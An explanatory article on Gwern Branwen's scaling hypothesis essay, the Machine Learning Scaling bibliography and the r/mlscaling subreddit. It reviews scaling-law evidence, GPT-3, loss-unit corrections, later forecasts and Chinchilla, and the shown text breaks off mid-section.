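# Gwern's Scaling Hypothesis, the Machine Learning Scaling Bibliography and r/mlscaling: Claims, Evidence and Results

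## What the scaling hypothesis claimed in 2020

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that artificial neural networks of a simple, uniform design become steadily more intelligent as they get larger and train on more data with more computing power. It descends from connectionism, a school of AI research that expected intelligence to emerge from large numbers of simple connected units. For decades, few researchers held the hypothesis. Its best-known statement is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a response to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in a paper on 28 May 2020.

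Gwern Branwen is the pseudonym of a writer and independent researcher who publishes long essays on AI, statistics, genetics and psychology at Gwern.net. Gwern learned by editing Wikipedia before starting the site, and still keeps face and voice private.

The essay began as a commentary in Gwern's monthly newsletter, *May 2020 News* (2020), and then moved to its own page, which Gwern has continued to edit. One passage is dated 26 October 2020, a footnote describes the field as of December 2020, and a bracketed remark dates from October 2025.

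### Loss, compute and power laws

A language model such as GPT-3 takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the network) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Researchers also report perplexity, which is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

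In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported how the loss depends on size. They trained Transformers, the network design behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Whenever one quantity was the bottleneck and the others were ample, the loss followed a power law. For the number of parameters N, leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions, the fit was

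L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, in nats.

With an exponent that small, gains are slow but very regular. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95 from any starting point on the curve, so the results fall on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. At a fixed size, changing the network's depth and width moved the loss by only a few percent.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, followed a similar law with an exponent of about 0.05. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a million billion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any larger compute budget on bigger models and little on more data, a rule that Hoffmann and colleagues revised in 2022. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the curves were straight, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?*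 (2025) still described the reason as unclear.

### GPT-3 as a test

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a set of eight models with nearly the same design as GPT-2. The largest had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times GPT-2's 1.5 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which agrees with the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

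The paper's title refers to few-shot learning, another ability that came with size. Users could put a few worked examples of a task into the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and the model would do the task on new cases without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA benchmark correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, it scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, against a previous best of 68%. It did poorly on other tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another and some kinds of reading comprehension.

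Gwern did not believe in scaling at first. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec had forecast AI from the price of hardware. He expected affordable machines to reach the range between lizard and mouse in the 2010s and rival the human brain in the 2020s, with capable programs following once researchers could afford to run them. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, kept updating such extrapolations on his blog. Gwern recalled in August 2024, in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, that Legg expected a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, by 2030. The essay puts Legg's date for AGI at about 2028.

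Gwern read this in the 2000s and thought it was magical thinking, believing that algorithms required deep insight and that no amount of hardware would produce them. Gwern's view changed slowly, first because of the image classifiers of the early 2010s, which ran on consumer graphics cards, and then because of years of papers in which networks grew and their uses spread. GPT-3 became "the crucial test". A model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 should have produced far better results if the scaling hypothesis was right, and a dull paper if it was wrong.

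That account was written four years later, but the 2020 text supports it. In it, Gwern admitted suspecting, from the models between GPT-2 and GPT-3, that the scaling curves had begun to bend and that growth beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 therefore contradicted Gwern's own expectation, which makes the change of mind more credible. The test is weaker, however, because nobody had defined in advance what would count as impressive.

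Others were unimpressed by the same results. The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, published a post titled "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" within days. Nostalgebraist argued that GPT-2 had already shown that bigger Transformers do surprising things, and that GPT-3 showed this again at a larger scale. Nostalgebraist also found the few-shot results weak. On the SuperGLUE benchmark, one example helped, but further examples added little. In the arithmetic tests, the model saw 50 solved sums before each question, and nostalgebraist found it hard to see what the last of them could add. In the discussion that followed, nostalgebraist suggested that a better experiment would use an invented arithmetic with altered rules, which a general reasoner should learn about as easily as the real one.

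The dispute in the comments was about whether abilities improve as loss falls smoothly. nostalgebraist pointed to tasks on which scores had flattened out well below those of models trained specially for them. A commenter called dxu replied that a plateau proved little, because scores on several other tasks had been flat or noisy up to 13 billion parameters and had then jumped at 175 billion. The plots were noisy enough to fit both interpretations. nostalgebraist later withdrew some of the scorn, conceding that it had seemed obvious that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice and that OpenAI's release of the model to outside users had been a surprise. nostalgebraist still maintained that calling the effect "meta-learning" had caused confusion.

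In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, Gwern described "disappointing paper" as the consensus of the time, which slightly overstates it. On LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, the comment with the most votes during the dispute treated GPT-3 as confirming an important prediction. According to the interview, Gwern's anger was at Twitter, where people criticized GPT-3 for not even setting records.

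### From spelling to reasoning

The essay's argument starts from what Gwern called the blessings of scale. In most research small things are hard and large ones impossible, but Gwern observed that in deep learning, bigger networks, datasets and problems make learning faster and more stable and improve generalisation. For example, an agent trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learns those levels one by one and gets worse at others, while an agent trained on thousands begins to cope with levels it has never seen. Gwern gives many similar examples from image generation, robotics and board games. Nearly all are successes chosen to support the argument, so they are better evidence that scale often helped than that it must help.

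Gwern suggested an explanation for how scaling leads networks to generalise, drawing on several strands of research and presenting the question as unsettled. On this account, a large network contains a vast number of small sub-models, and training favours those that predict the data most simply. A table of tens of thousands of sums may take no more room than a general procedure for addition, so a small network with little data will memorise the sums. But a table of all the arithmetic on the internet would be too large, so with enough data the network learns to add instead. Gwern summarised this as "neural nets are lazy", meaning that they generalise when the training data leave no simpler option. By the same reasoning, a network trained on a huge number of slightly different tasks does best by learning how to learn new ones.

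Gwern argued that a model trained only to reduce its loss when predicting the next character must eventually capture logic, causes, persistent objects and other minds, because people's writing depends on them. The order in which it captures them depends on how much each one reduces the loss. Gwern illustrated this with rough figures, in bits per character, from watching small networks train.

| What the model has picked up | Approximate loss, bits per character |
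|---|---|
| Nothing; every byte equally likely | 8 |
| Frequencies of letters and spaces | 5 |
| Words, spelling, punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Sentences that make sense | 2 |
| A few sentences at a time that sound human | 1–2 |

A language model improves quickly at first because it can learn from every character, but what remains to be learned comes up rarely and depends on clues far apart in the text. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, any reader would notice "he" in place of "she", yet a model that always got such pronouns right would gain less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guessed. Describing a character as alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the average error. Gwern wrote that people reach about 0.7 bits per character, so the remaining gap between model and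 human must include everything the model still gets wrong, such as common sense, theory of mind and sustained argument. He summarized this as "The last bits are deepest." He compared it to human life, in which nearly everyone handles ordinary moments equally well, but one bad decision among millions can lead to prison.

A model's use of distant clues can be measured. Kaplan and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time. The two did equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but LSTMs did worse than Transformers on later tokens, where there was more context to use. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures this precisely by splitting the loss into the contributions of each additional token of context, which shows how a model improves as it learns to use longer stretches of text.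 These results fit Gwern's account of where the later gains come from, but they don't show whether using distant context amounts to reasoning.

In October 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues reported evidence on the last bits from image models in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They trained models to predict pictures piece by piece and then adapted them to recognise objects. Recognition kept improving with model size even where the prediction loss had almost stopped falling, and they concluded that important meaning may lie in the last few bits. Their experiments with mathematics problems supported the hypothesis less. Larger models did better on problems harder than those in training, but only as much as their better performance on the training distribution would predict.

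### The strong hypothesis, the weak one, and the doubts

Gwern drew from all this the strong scaling hypothesis, which says that once researchers have an architecture that scales, such as the Transformer, they can simply train larger and larger networks and "ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally" as the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. Gwern compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain.

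The weak scaling hypothesis was Gwern's name for the view at DeepMind that AGI needs many separate inventions, such as memory, exploration and planning, which researchers must find one at a time, perhaps with neuroscience as a guide. Compute helps in the search, and each module can be scaled up once somebody has invented it. Under both the weak and strong hypotheses, large amounts of compute matter, but they differ on whether researchers have to design the missing abilities. GPT-3's few-shot learning was therefore important evidence for Gwern, because nobody had designed it into the model. The label is an outsider's reading of DeepMind, and Gwern also used it in forecasting which laboratories would follow OpenAI.

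Gwern then gave reasons to doubt the claim that perfect prediction requires understanding. It had always seemed to Gwern "an argument admitting neither confutation nor conviction", too much like a magic trick. Computer science has many methods that would solve AI in theory but need a computer larger than the universe, and pretraining might have been another. Learning the subtle lessons might take more text than exists. The models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, or their architecture might be unable to form abstractions at any size. Training might also work but be wasted because the network kept learning facts and never learned to reason.

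The reply was, in effect, that GPT-3 had worked. This is a good answer to the worry that the curves would bend before 175 billion parameters. It is a weaker answer to the worry about the supply of text, because GPT-3 was trained on less than one full pass through its largest source, a filtered crawl of the web. The dispute over arithmetic shows how hard it was to interpret the evidence on the last worry. The power law forecast the loss, but not which abilities would emerge or when. When an imaginary questioner asked what a larger model would learn, Gwern answered "I don't know" and added that nobody else seemed to know either. Kaplan and colleagues had likewise warned that a smooth loss curve may hide sudden changes in ability.

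### The extrapolations

For the loss Gwern did have numbers. The formula, which OpenAI had fitted to the GPT-3 family of models, was

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

with C in petaflop/s-days. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about a tenth. GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days give 1.73. A successor with a thousand times as much compute would reach 1.24, a further drop of 28%.

In a footnote *The Scaling Hypothesis* goes on to human level. Gwern guessed that GPT-3 made about twice the error of a person, which puts people at 0.86. Solving the formula for that loss gives some 8 billion petaflop/s-days, or 2.2 million times the compute of GPT-3. Two dates followed:

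- If the compute of the largest training runs kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, 22 doublings would take a little over six years. Gwern wrote 2027.
- If budgets were the constraint, the run would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020, GPT-3 having cost about $5 million. With the cost of a given performance halving every 16 months, it would come down to about $1 billion in 2038.

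Gwern called the exercise irresponsible and remarked that the first date was a good reason to expect the doubling to stop. At the essay's own rate of falling costs, the 2027 run would still have needed roughly $400 billion. The 16-month figure came from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who had measured how fast the compute needed to reach a fixed accuracy in classifying images was falling. Gwern's newsletter had reported their result, and the essay applied the rate to the price of language models.

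A larger slip concerns the units. Gwern took GPT-2's loss to be about 3.3, the base-2 logarithm of its perplexity of 10, and concluded that GPT-3 had halved it. But 3.3 is in bits, and the formula gives nats. Henighan and colleagues print the same law as (C / 3.47 × 10⁸)^(−0.048), which works out to 2.57 × C^(−0.048), and state the unit as nats per token. In nats a perplexity of 10 is a loss of 2.30, and the formula of Kaplan and colleagues for a model with 1.5 billion parameters gives 2.30 as well. GPT-3 therefore cut the loss by about 25%. (The comparison is approximate, because OpenAI trained the two models on different collections of text.)

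The correction does little to weaken the argument. Gwern had asked what a further 30% fall might bring, given how much a 50% fall had brought. In the correct units, the predicted relative improvement from the next thousandfold increase was about as large as the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

It is a bigger problem for the comparison with people, as putting all the figures in the same units shows. Kaplan and colleagues counted 4.3 characters per token in their web text, which allows a rough conversion.

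| | Nats per token | Bits per token | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 0.77 |
| Human level in the essay's main text | 2.09 | 3.01 | 0.70 |
| GPT-3 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3 with 1,000 times the compute | 1.24 | 1.80 | 0.42 |
| Human level in the essay's footnote | 0.86 | 1.24 | 0.29 |

The essay thus gives two very different figures for human performance, and GPT-3 had already passed one of them. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its model Gopher, lists GPT-3 at 0.624 bits per byte on a large collection of web pages. A byte of English text is close to one character, so this result is again below 0.7 bits per character.

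As Gwern had said, the benchmarks were spotty. No human scores existed for GPT-2's web text or for the Penn Tree Bank, a standard collection of newspaper text. OpenAI had given a human perplexity of 1 to 2 for LAMBADA without citing a source. The One Billion Word benchmark had a human perplexity of 12, and *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) traced where it came from. Earlier researchers had estimated it without testing how well people predict text. They had asked people to rate how human various sentences sounded, fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models, and extended the curve far beyond its data.

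Shlegeris and colleagues ran such a test. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses at the next token of ordinary web text and were right 29% of the time, against 56% for GPT-3. A model with 125 million parameters beat every participant, and five hours of practice made little difference. The gap shrank considerably on tokens that were whole words. The odd way models split text may have handicapped people, or limiting the comparison to whole words may have left out tokens on which models have an advantage, such as rare names. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. In a second experiment, which estimated perplexity from people's choices between pairs of tokens, humans also did worse than small models.

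By the crude measure of average loss, machines had overtaken people before GPT-3 existed, but they still failed at things any adult can do. Gwern's argument still holds in its strict form, which requires a model to match a person on every string, including trick questions and mathematics lessons. An average over web pages cannot show that, and the figure of 0.86 is not a threshold of intelligence. The dates based on that figure are also sensitive to small changes in it, because the exponent is so small that raising the assumed human loss by 10% would have cut the required compute to about a seventh.

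The trend may also not continue that far. Kaplan and colleagues had calculated that their laws for compute and for data would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, give or take an order of magnitude, and that the trend must break at or before that point. GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days and 1.73 nats per token, was already close to it. Gwern knew of the crossing but assumed that it lay about three orders of magnitude further on. The formula also leaves out the inherent unpredictability of text, which sets a minimum loss for any model. If that minimum is higher than 0.86, no amount of compute reaches Gwern's human level, and in October 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not yet say what the minimum was.

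## How the bibliography and r/mlscaling gathered the evidence

GPT-3 was one model trained on one kind of data, so the case for a general pattern had to come from other experiments. Gwern first collected these in the monthly newsletter, with a line or two on what each paper had found. In *October 2020 News* (2020), Gwern wrote of the paper by Henighan and colleagues that GPT-3 was "not a fluke nor language-specific", because models of images, video and mathematics had improved with size in the same way. Gwern then announced r/mlscaling, a board on Reddit where members post and discuss links, on 30 October 2020, according to LessWrong's *Scaling Laws*, an index of posts on the subject.

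Gwern's notice *ML Scaling Subreddit* restricts r/mlscaling to work with "big numbers: billions of parameters, millions of n, petaflops", where n is the number of training examples. Gwern compared this work to high-energy physics because it needs specialised methods, large investments and consortia, while most machine-learning research is far smaller. The subreddit's topics include how and why such models work, who will pay for them, and their global consequences. In early 2021, Gwern made nearly all the posts.

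### The quarrel behind the bibliography

The bibliography followed on 23 October 2021. Gwern's stated reason was irritation that people were again discussing a paper from the previous year, when many of them seemed not to know what real research on scaling laws looked like. The subreddit and the essay were both long, so Gwern made a shorter, more orderly list.

*The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) drew on 1,058 papers to compare how well models did on standard tests with how much computation they used. Few of the papers reported the computation. For ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification, 62 models had a usable count of operations. On logarithmic axes, the error rate fell with a slope of −0.11 as compute increased, so the compute required grew as roughly the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7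 to 13.9. Extrapolating from this, Thompson and colleagues estimated that cutting the best error rate from 11.5% to 5% would take 100,000 times as much compute and cost about $100 billion. They did not expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that progress would stall unless deep learning became much more efficient.

On 16 July 2020, Gwern replied in an Alignment Forum thread on the preprint that Thompson and colleagues had ignored existing controlled experiments in favour of "grabbing random datapoints from the overall literature". Those experiments kept a network's design fixed and varied its size. A commenter later accused Gwern of not having read the paper, because its tables cited such experiments. Gwern answered that the tables came from a version posted two years after the criticism, and the commenter apologised in LessWrong's copy of the thread. The first version's reference list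 supports Gwern, since it includes neither Kaplan and colleagues nor the Baidu study described below.

The argument resumed in autumn 2021, probably because Thompson and colleagues took their case to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in *The Great AI Reckoning* (2021). A panel of researchers discussed the article in AIhub's *Are deep learning's returns diminishing?* (2021).

Gwern had the stronger argument about method. Published models differ in design, data and date as well as in compute, so a line fitted to their results cannot show what more compute alone would have done. Compute accounted for only 43% of the variation in the ImageNet results. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend, it explained another 12%, and they estimated that three years of better algorithms were equivalent to ten times the compute.

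In the second version, of July 2022, Thompson and colleagues extended the survey to 1,527 papers and defended it by arguing that researchers who vary the compute of their own models miss innovation across the field. That is a fair defence if the question is how much compute past progress took. But they limited the survey to tests with exact right and wrong answers, which excluded generative language models, the main subject of Gwern's case.

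The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests about how much compute progress takes. A ninth-power law means that halving the ImageNet error takes about 500 times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues' law for language models implies that halving the loss takes about a million times as much, though an error rate and a loss are not directly comparable. Thompson and colleagues took such figures as a sign that progress through more compute was coming to an end, while Gwern thought the last small reductions in loss were worth the money.

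### What is on the list

Gwern's bibliography, *Machine Learning Scaling*, opens with a few general papers, followed by a group on the GPT models. It then groups papers on translation, vision, speech and recommendation systems, mostly without headings. Sections near the end cover reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), theory and history. The history section goes back to a 1987 paper on how people and animals generalise.

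Many entries are bare titles. Others have a short note in brackets giving the main result. For a paper on pruning, which means removing parameters from a network, the note says that large cuts do not hurt performance at first, but performance then worsens along a power law and finally levels off at "tiny but bad models". Notes this short give the shape of a curve but very little about how it was measured.

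One of the unannotated entries is *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. It came out more than two years before GPT-3. The team took leading network designs for four kinds of task, shuffled each training set, and cut it into portions that roughly doubled in size, starting at 0.1% of the whole or less. For each portion, they searched for the model size that did best on one fixed set of test examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics processor time.

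In each case the error followed a power law, error = α × m^β, where m is the number of training examples. The constant α sets the height of the curve and the exponent β sets its steepness. The last column below is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the curves continue.

| Task | Measure | Exponent β | Extra data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | −0.066 | 36,000 times |
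| Predicting the next character | Loss | −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | Tokens wrong | −0.128 | 225 times |
| Recognising speech | Characters wrong | −0.299 | 10 times |
| Classifying images | First guess wrong | −0.309 | 9 times |

Existing theory had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1, meaning that four times or twice the data, respectively, would halve the error. Language needed by far the most data, which helps explain why so few people expected much from simply enlarging language models.

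Hestness and colleagues also found that a better design lowered the curve without making it steeper. Two quite different networks for predicting words had almost the same exponent. Switching to another optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, cut the loss on characters by about 5% at every size but did not change the slope. These results support the strong scaling hypothesis more directly than the power law does, because they suggest that an invention brings a one-off gain while scaling up continues to bring improvements. The support is limited because they had tried only a handful of designs and said only that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

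They also described where the law stops applying. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image classifiers did no better than guessing. With enough data, they expected the error to level off at a floor set by mislabelled examples and unpredictability in the task, but none of their real applications had reached it.

### Hex, and paying at either end

Researchers can study scaling without a rich laboratory, though the comparison with high-energy physics might suggest otherwise. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used about 500 hours of training on consumer graphics cards. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. The rules are the same on any size of board, so Jones could vary the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the model.

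Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for learning a game from self-play. A network suggests moves, a search through possible continuations improves on them, and the network learns from the resulting games. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, played them against each other, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. The best also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size, to anchor the ratings.

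Jones then drew a frontier for each board, showing the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The frontier starts flat at the level of random play, rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and flattens again at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute adds 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven, so the largest board needs nearly 120,000 times as much as the smallest. Frontiers fitted to small boards predicted those of larger boards well, and the predictions improved as Jones included more small boards.

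Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, as if a model had learned a key insight, but found no jumps. Jones warned that this might be specific to Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work by Neumann and Gros, who found similar scaling with compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

A side experiment, suggested by Jared Kaplan, examined test-time compute, the computing power a trained model uses while working on an answer. In Hex, this is the search before each move. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512 and found that training and search could substitute for each other. Ten times more training made up for about fifteen times less search, until the search was down to a single position. This surprised Jones, who had thought search needed much less compute than training. Jones's explanation was that search has to improve play only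 in the current position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up.

Gwern's note summarizes all this as "2× FLOPS = 66% victory" and "10× training = 15× runtime". The numbers are right, but the note omits the warning about Hex.

### Choosing the successes

Gwern describes the bibliography as a list of papers "showing smooth scaling". Such a list can show that smooth scaling occurs in many fields, but not how often scaling is smooth. Yet the first entry is a negative result, a 2016 paper on whether image networks need to be deep and convolutional (applying the same small filter across a whole picture), on which Gwern comments "wrong, but why?"

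Gwern also lists *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* without comment. The 2022 paper describes scaling curves as several power laws joined by bends. Its lead author, Caballero, later pointed out that if the next bend is sharp enough, the data before it can't be used to predict when it will come.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) made a less selective check by re-examining 46 tasks chosen for an earlier study, which had reported reliable scaling. A downstream task is a job that users might want done, such as answering questions, as opposed to predicting text. On 18 of the 46 tasks (39%), performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to interpret, or jumped suddenly.

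The pattern also depended on how researchers measured it. When they compared models trained on two different collections of web text, which models looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. A common-sense test gave an erratic curve in one project and a clean one in another, although both projects had trained their models on the same collection.

These results weaken the inference from lower loss to greater ability, where the strong scaling hypothesis makes its boldest claim, but they don't contradict the scaling law for loss. The 39% figure still overstates the evidence against Gwern's view, because sudden improvements count as irregular and Gwern had never claimed to know which abilities would appear when. Lourie and colleagues add that their data come from two projects that may share biases, and that better measurement might remove some of the irregularity.

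The best answer to the charge that the loss results were selected is a forecast made in advance. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final loss on a private codebase. Because the forecast came first, OpenAI could not have chosen the curve to fit the result, though it could have left a failed prediction unpublished.

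Selection also happens inside the experiments, so the smooth curves describe networks that researchers have already made to work. When their largest language models began to drift above the line, Hestness and colleagues took it as a sign of poor settings, changed the learning rate and the number of examples processed at once, and usually closed much of the gap. This is good engineering, since networks do become harder to train as they grow. Signals passing through a wider or deeper network can blow up or die away unless its designers compensate. A bug that lets some of the upcoming text leak into the input may do no harm in a small model but ruin a large one that learns to use it.

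In *October 2020 News*, Gwern quotes the saying that "neural networks want to work" and asks how many serious bugs researchers never notice. Gwern's own group had just traced its poor generated images to such a bug. That experience makes "wrong, but why?" a reasonable response to a single negative result. It is risky as a general policy, because anyone who blames every failure on the set-up and credits every success to scale can no longer find out that the hypothesis is false.

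### After 2022

Few entries in the bibliography are later than 2022. By then Gwern was sorting papers by tagging the annotated links on the site instead. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes old notes that Gwern reread for this purpose, on papers from a few years earlier that called a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters "massively pretrained", treated a million sentences as a huge dataset, and presented networks of 20 layers as an achievement.

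The *"AI scaling" directory* collects the tagged items, with entries up to June 2026. It is much longer and looser than the bibliography, mixing research with interviews, personal essays, and news about staff leaving Elon Musk's company xAI. It is also less one-sided. Alongside the successes, Gwern filed an attempt to replicate a well-known scaling law, a study of amateurish tricks that beat superhuman Go programs, and an essay against using large general-purpose models to forecast time series. But a tag only marks an item as relevant, so the directory can't be used to count the evidence for and against the hypothesis.

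In the comments on Gwern's 2021 announcement, the coordinator of another project recommended a different kind of record, the database that the research institute Epoch AI now maintains. It has a row for each milestone AI system, with columns for parameters, training compute and data. Its compilers also have to decide which systems to include as milestones, but anyone can download the rows, apply a stricter rule and recalculate the trend. The database is most useful for measuring how fast these inputs grew. Readers still need controlled experiments like those on Gwern's list to learn how much that growth improved the systems.

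## Forecasts of 2020 and 2022 and how they turned out

Gwern did not know what a larger model would learn, but had firm expectations about how people would respond to GPT-3. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, hardware was no longer the main obstacle. Google's two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, had the machines, money and staff to train a larger model. Gwern thought Google Brain was too concerned with products to try, and DeepMind too committed to the weak scaling hypothesis. He wrote that rivals lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not admit their mistake until it was too late. He thought few organisations were likely to change their research philosophy, let alone start an arms race.

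Gwern also said to watch whether organisations outside the usual circle began scaling. As of 26 October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3, no other dense model (one that uses all its parameters on every input) had passed even the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's Turing-NLG.

### The rivals follow

That changed within weeks. The model card in *Scaling Language Models* dates Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model, to December 2020. DeepMind published nothing about it for a year, so Gwern could not have known. Import AI (2021), a newsletter on AI research, called Gopher DeepMind's response to GPT-3 and grouped the company with Microsoft, Inspur and Huawei. Google followed with PaLM in April 2022. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue, lists PaLM at 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens.

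The forecast that few would follow therefore failed within two years. Gwern was more accurate about the pace. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's training compute, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If the compute of the largest runs had kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it did in the 2010s, it would have grown about a hundredfold in that time.

Gwern also seems to have been right about DeepMind. In UX Magazine's *the infinity machine*, an excerpt from Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book on the company, co-founder Demis Hassabis explains why he had doubted language models. He thought a machine could not learn from text alone how much a glass weighs or that it smashes when dropped. He also expected human behaviour to be too varied for the internet to cover, and was surprised that some fourteen trillion words were enough. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on the same book,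 adds that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force. Hassabis was speaking with hindsight, after ChatGPT's release, but DeepMind had already rejected the idea that language is intelligence expressed in its founding business plan.

Gwern wrongly expected this disbelief to last. The essay quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. OpenAI gave away the same kind of secret when it published the GPT-3 result, and a rival then needed much less conviction to copy it.

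The commercial race began with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Until then, AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models. According to *Book review*, OpenAI hurried because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". Google merged its two laboratories in April 2023. In a later note in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern writes that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, ordered the merger and told DeepMind to concentrate on a ChatGPT competitor, which became Gemini.

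In 2020 Gwern asked whether any organisation would treat GPT-3 as a "Sputnik moment". GPT-3 did not have that effect, but a free chatbot later did. The essay's question about whether GPT-3 would start an arms race now has a note beside it, dated 19 October 2025, that reads "Roughly, yes". It is unclear how much the "yes" covers, because the question also includes a system a hundred times larger, trained on video and robotics data and able to plan. An arms race is still described as unlikely in the essay's summary, which was a fair forecast of GPT-3's immediate effect but a poor one for the decade.

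### WinoGrande and ten trillion parameters

The essay's one forecast about test scores, based on "eyeballing the graphs", was that models would beat many benchmarks such as WinoGrande by the time they reached ten trillion parameters, 57 times the size of GPT-3. Each WinoGrande question is a sentence with a gap and two possible fillers, so guessing scores 50%. Changing one word elsewhere in the sentence reverses the answer.

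*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared four models on it without worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 70.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 70.1% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 73.0% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 74.9% |

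Tripling the parameters raised the score by less than three points. At that rate, a model with ten trillion parameters would have scored about 80%, well short of the 91.3% that specially trained models had already reached. But Chinchilla scored highest of the four models despite being the smallest.

Later models came much closer to human accuracy with far fewer parameters than Gwern had allowed. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report lists PaLM at about 85% and GPT-4 at 87.5%, both with five examples in the prompt, while people score about 94%. Gwern was roughly right that scaling would lead to success on the benchmark, but parameter count was the wrong measure of scale. The forecast can't be graded more strictly because "fall" has no defined threshold and OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size.

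### Chinchilla

Chinchilla came from an attempt to determine how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. A larger model needs more compute for each token, so the same amount of compute trains it on less text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that, given ten times the compute, laboratories should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Laboratories largely followed this advice, which is why three of the models above differ so much in size but were all trained on about 300 billion tokens.

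Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best division in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time, then found the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute.
- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the size of the model within each. The loss formed a valley, because small models could not learn enough and large ones saw too little text.
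- They fitted a single formula to all the results: L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

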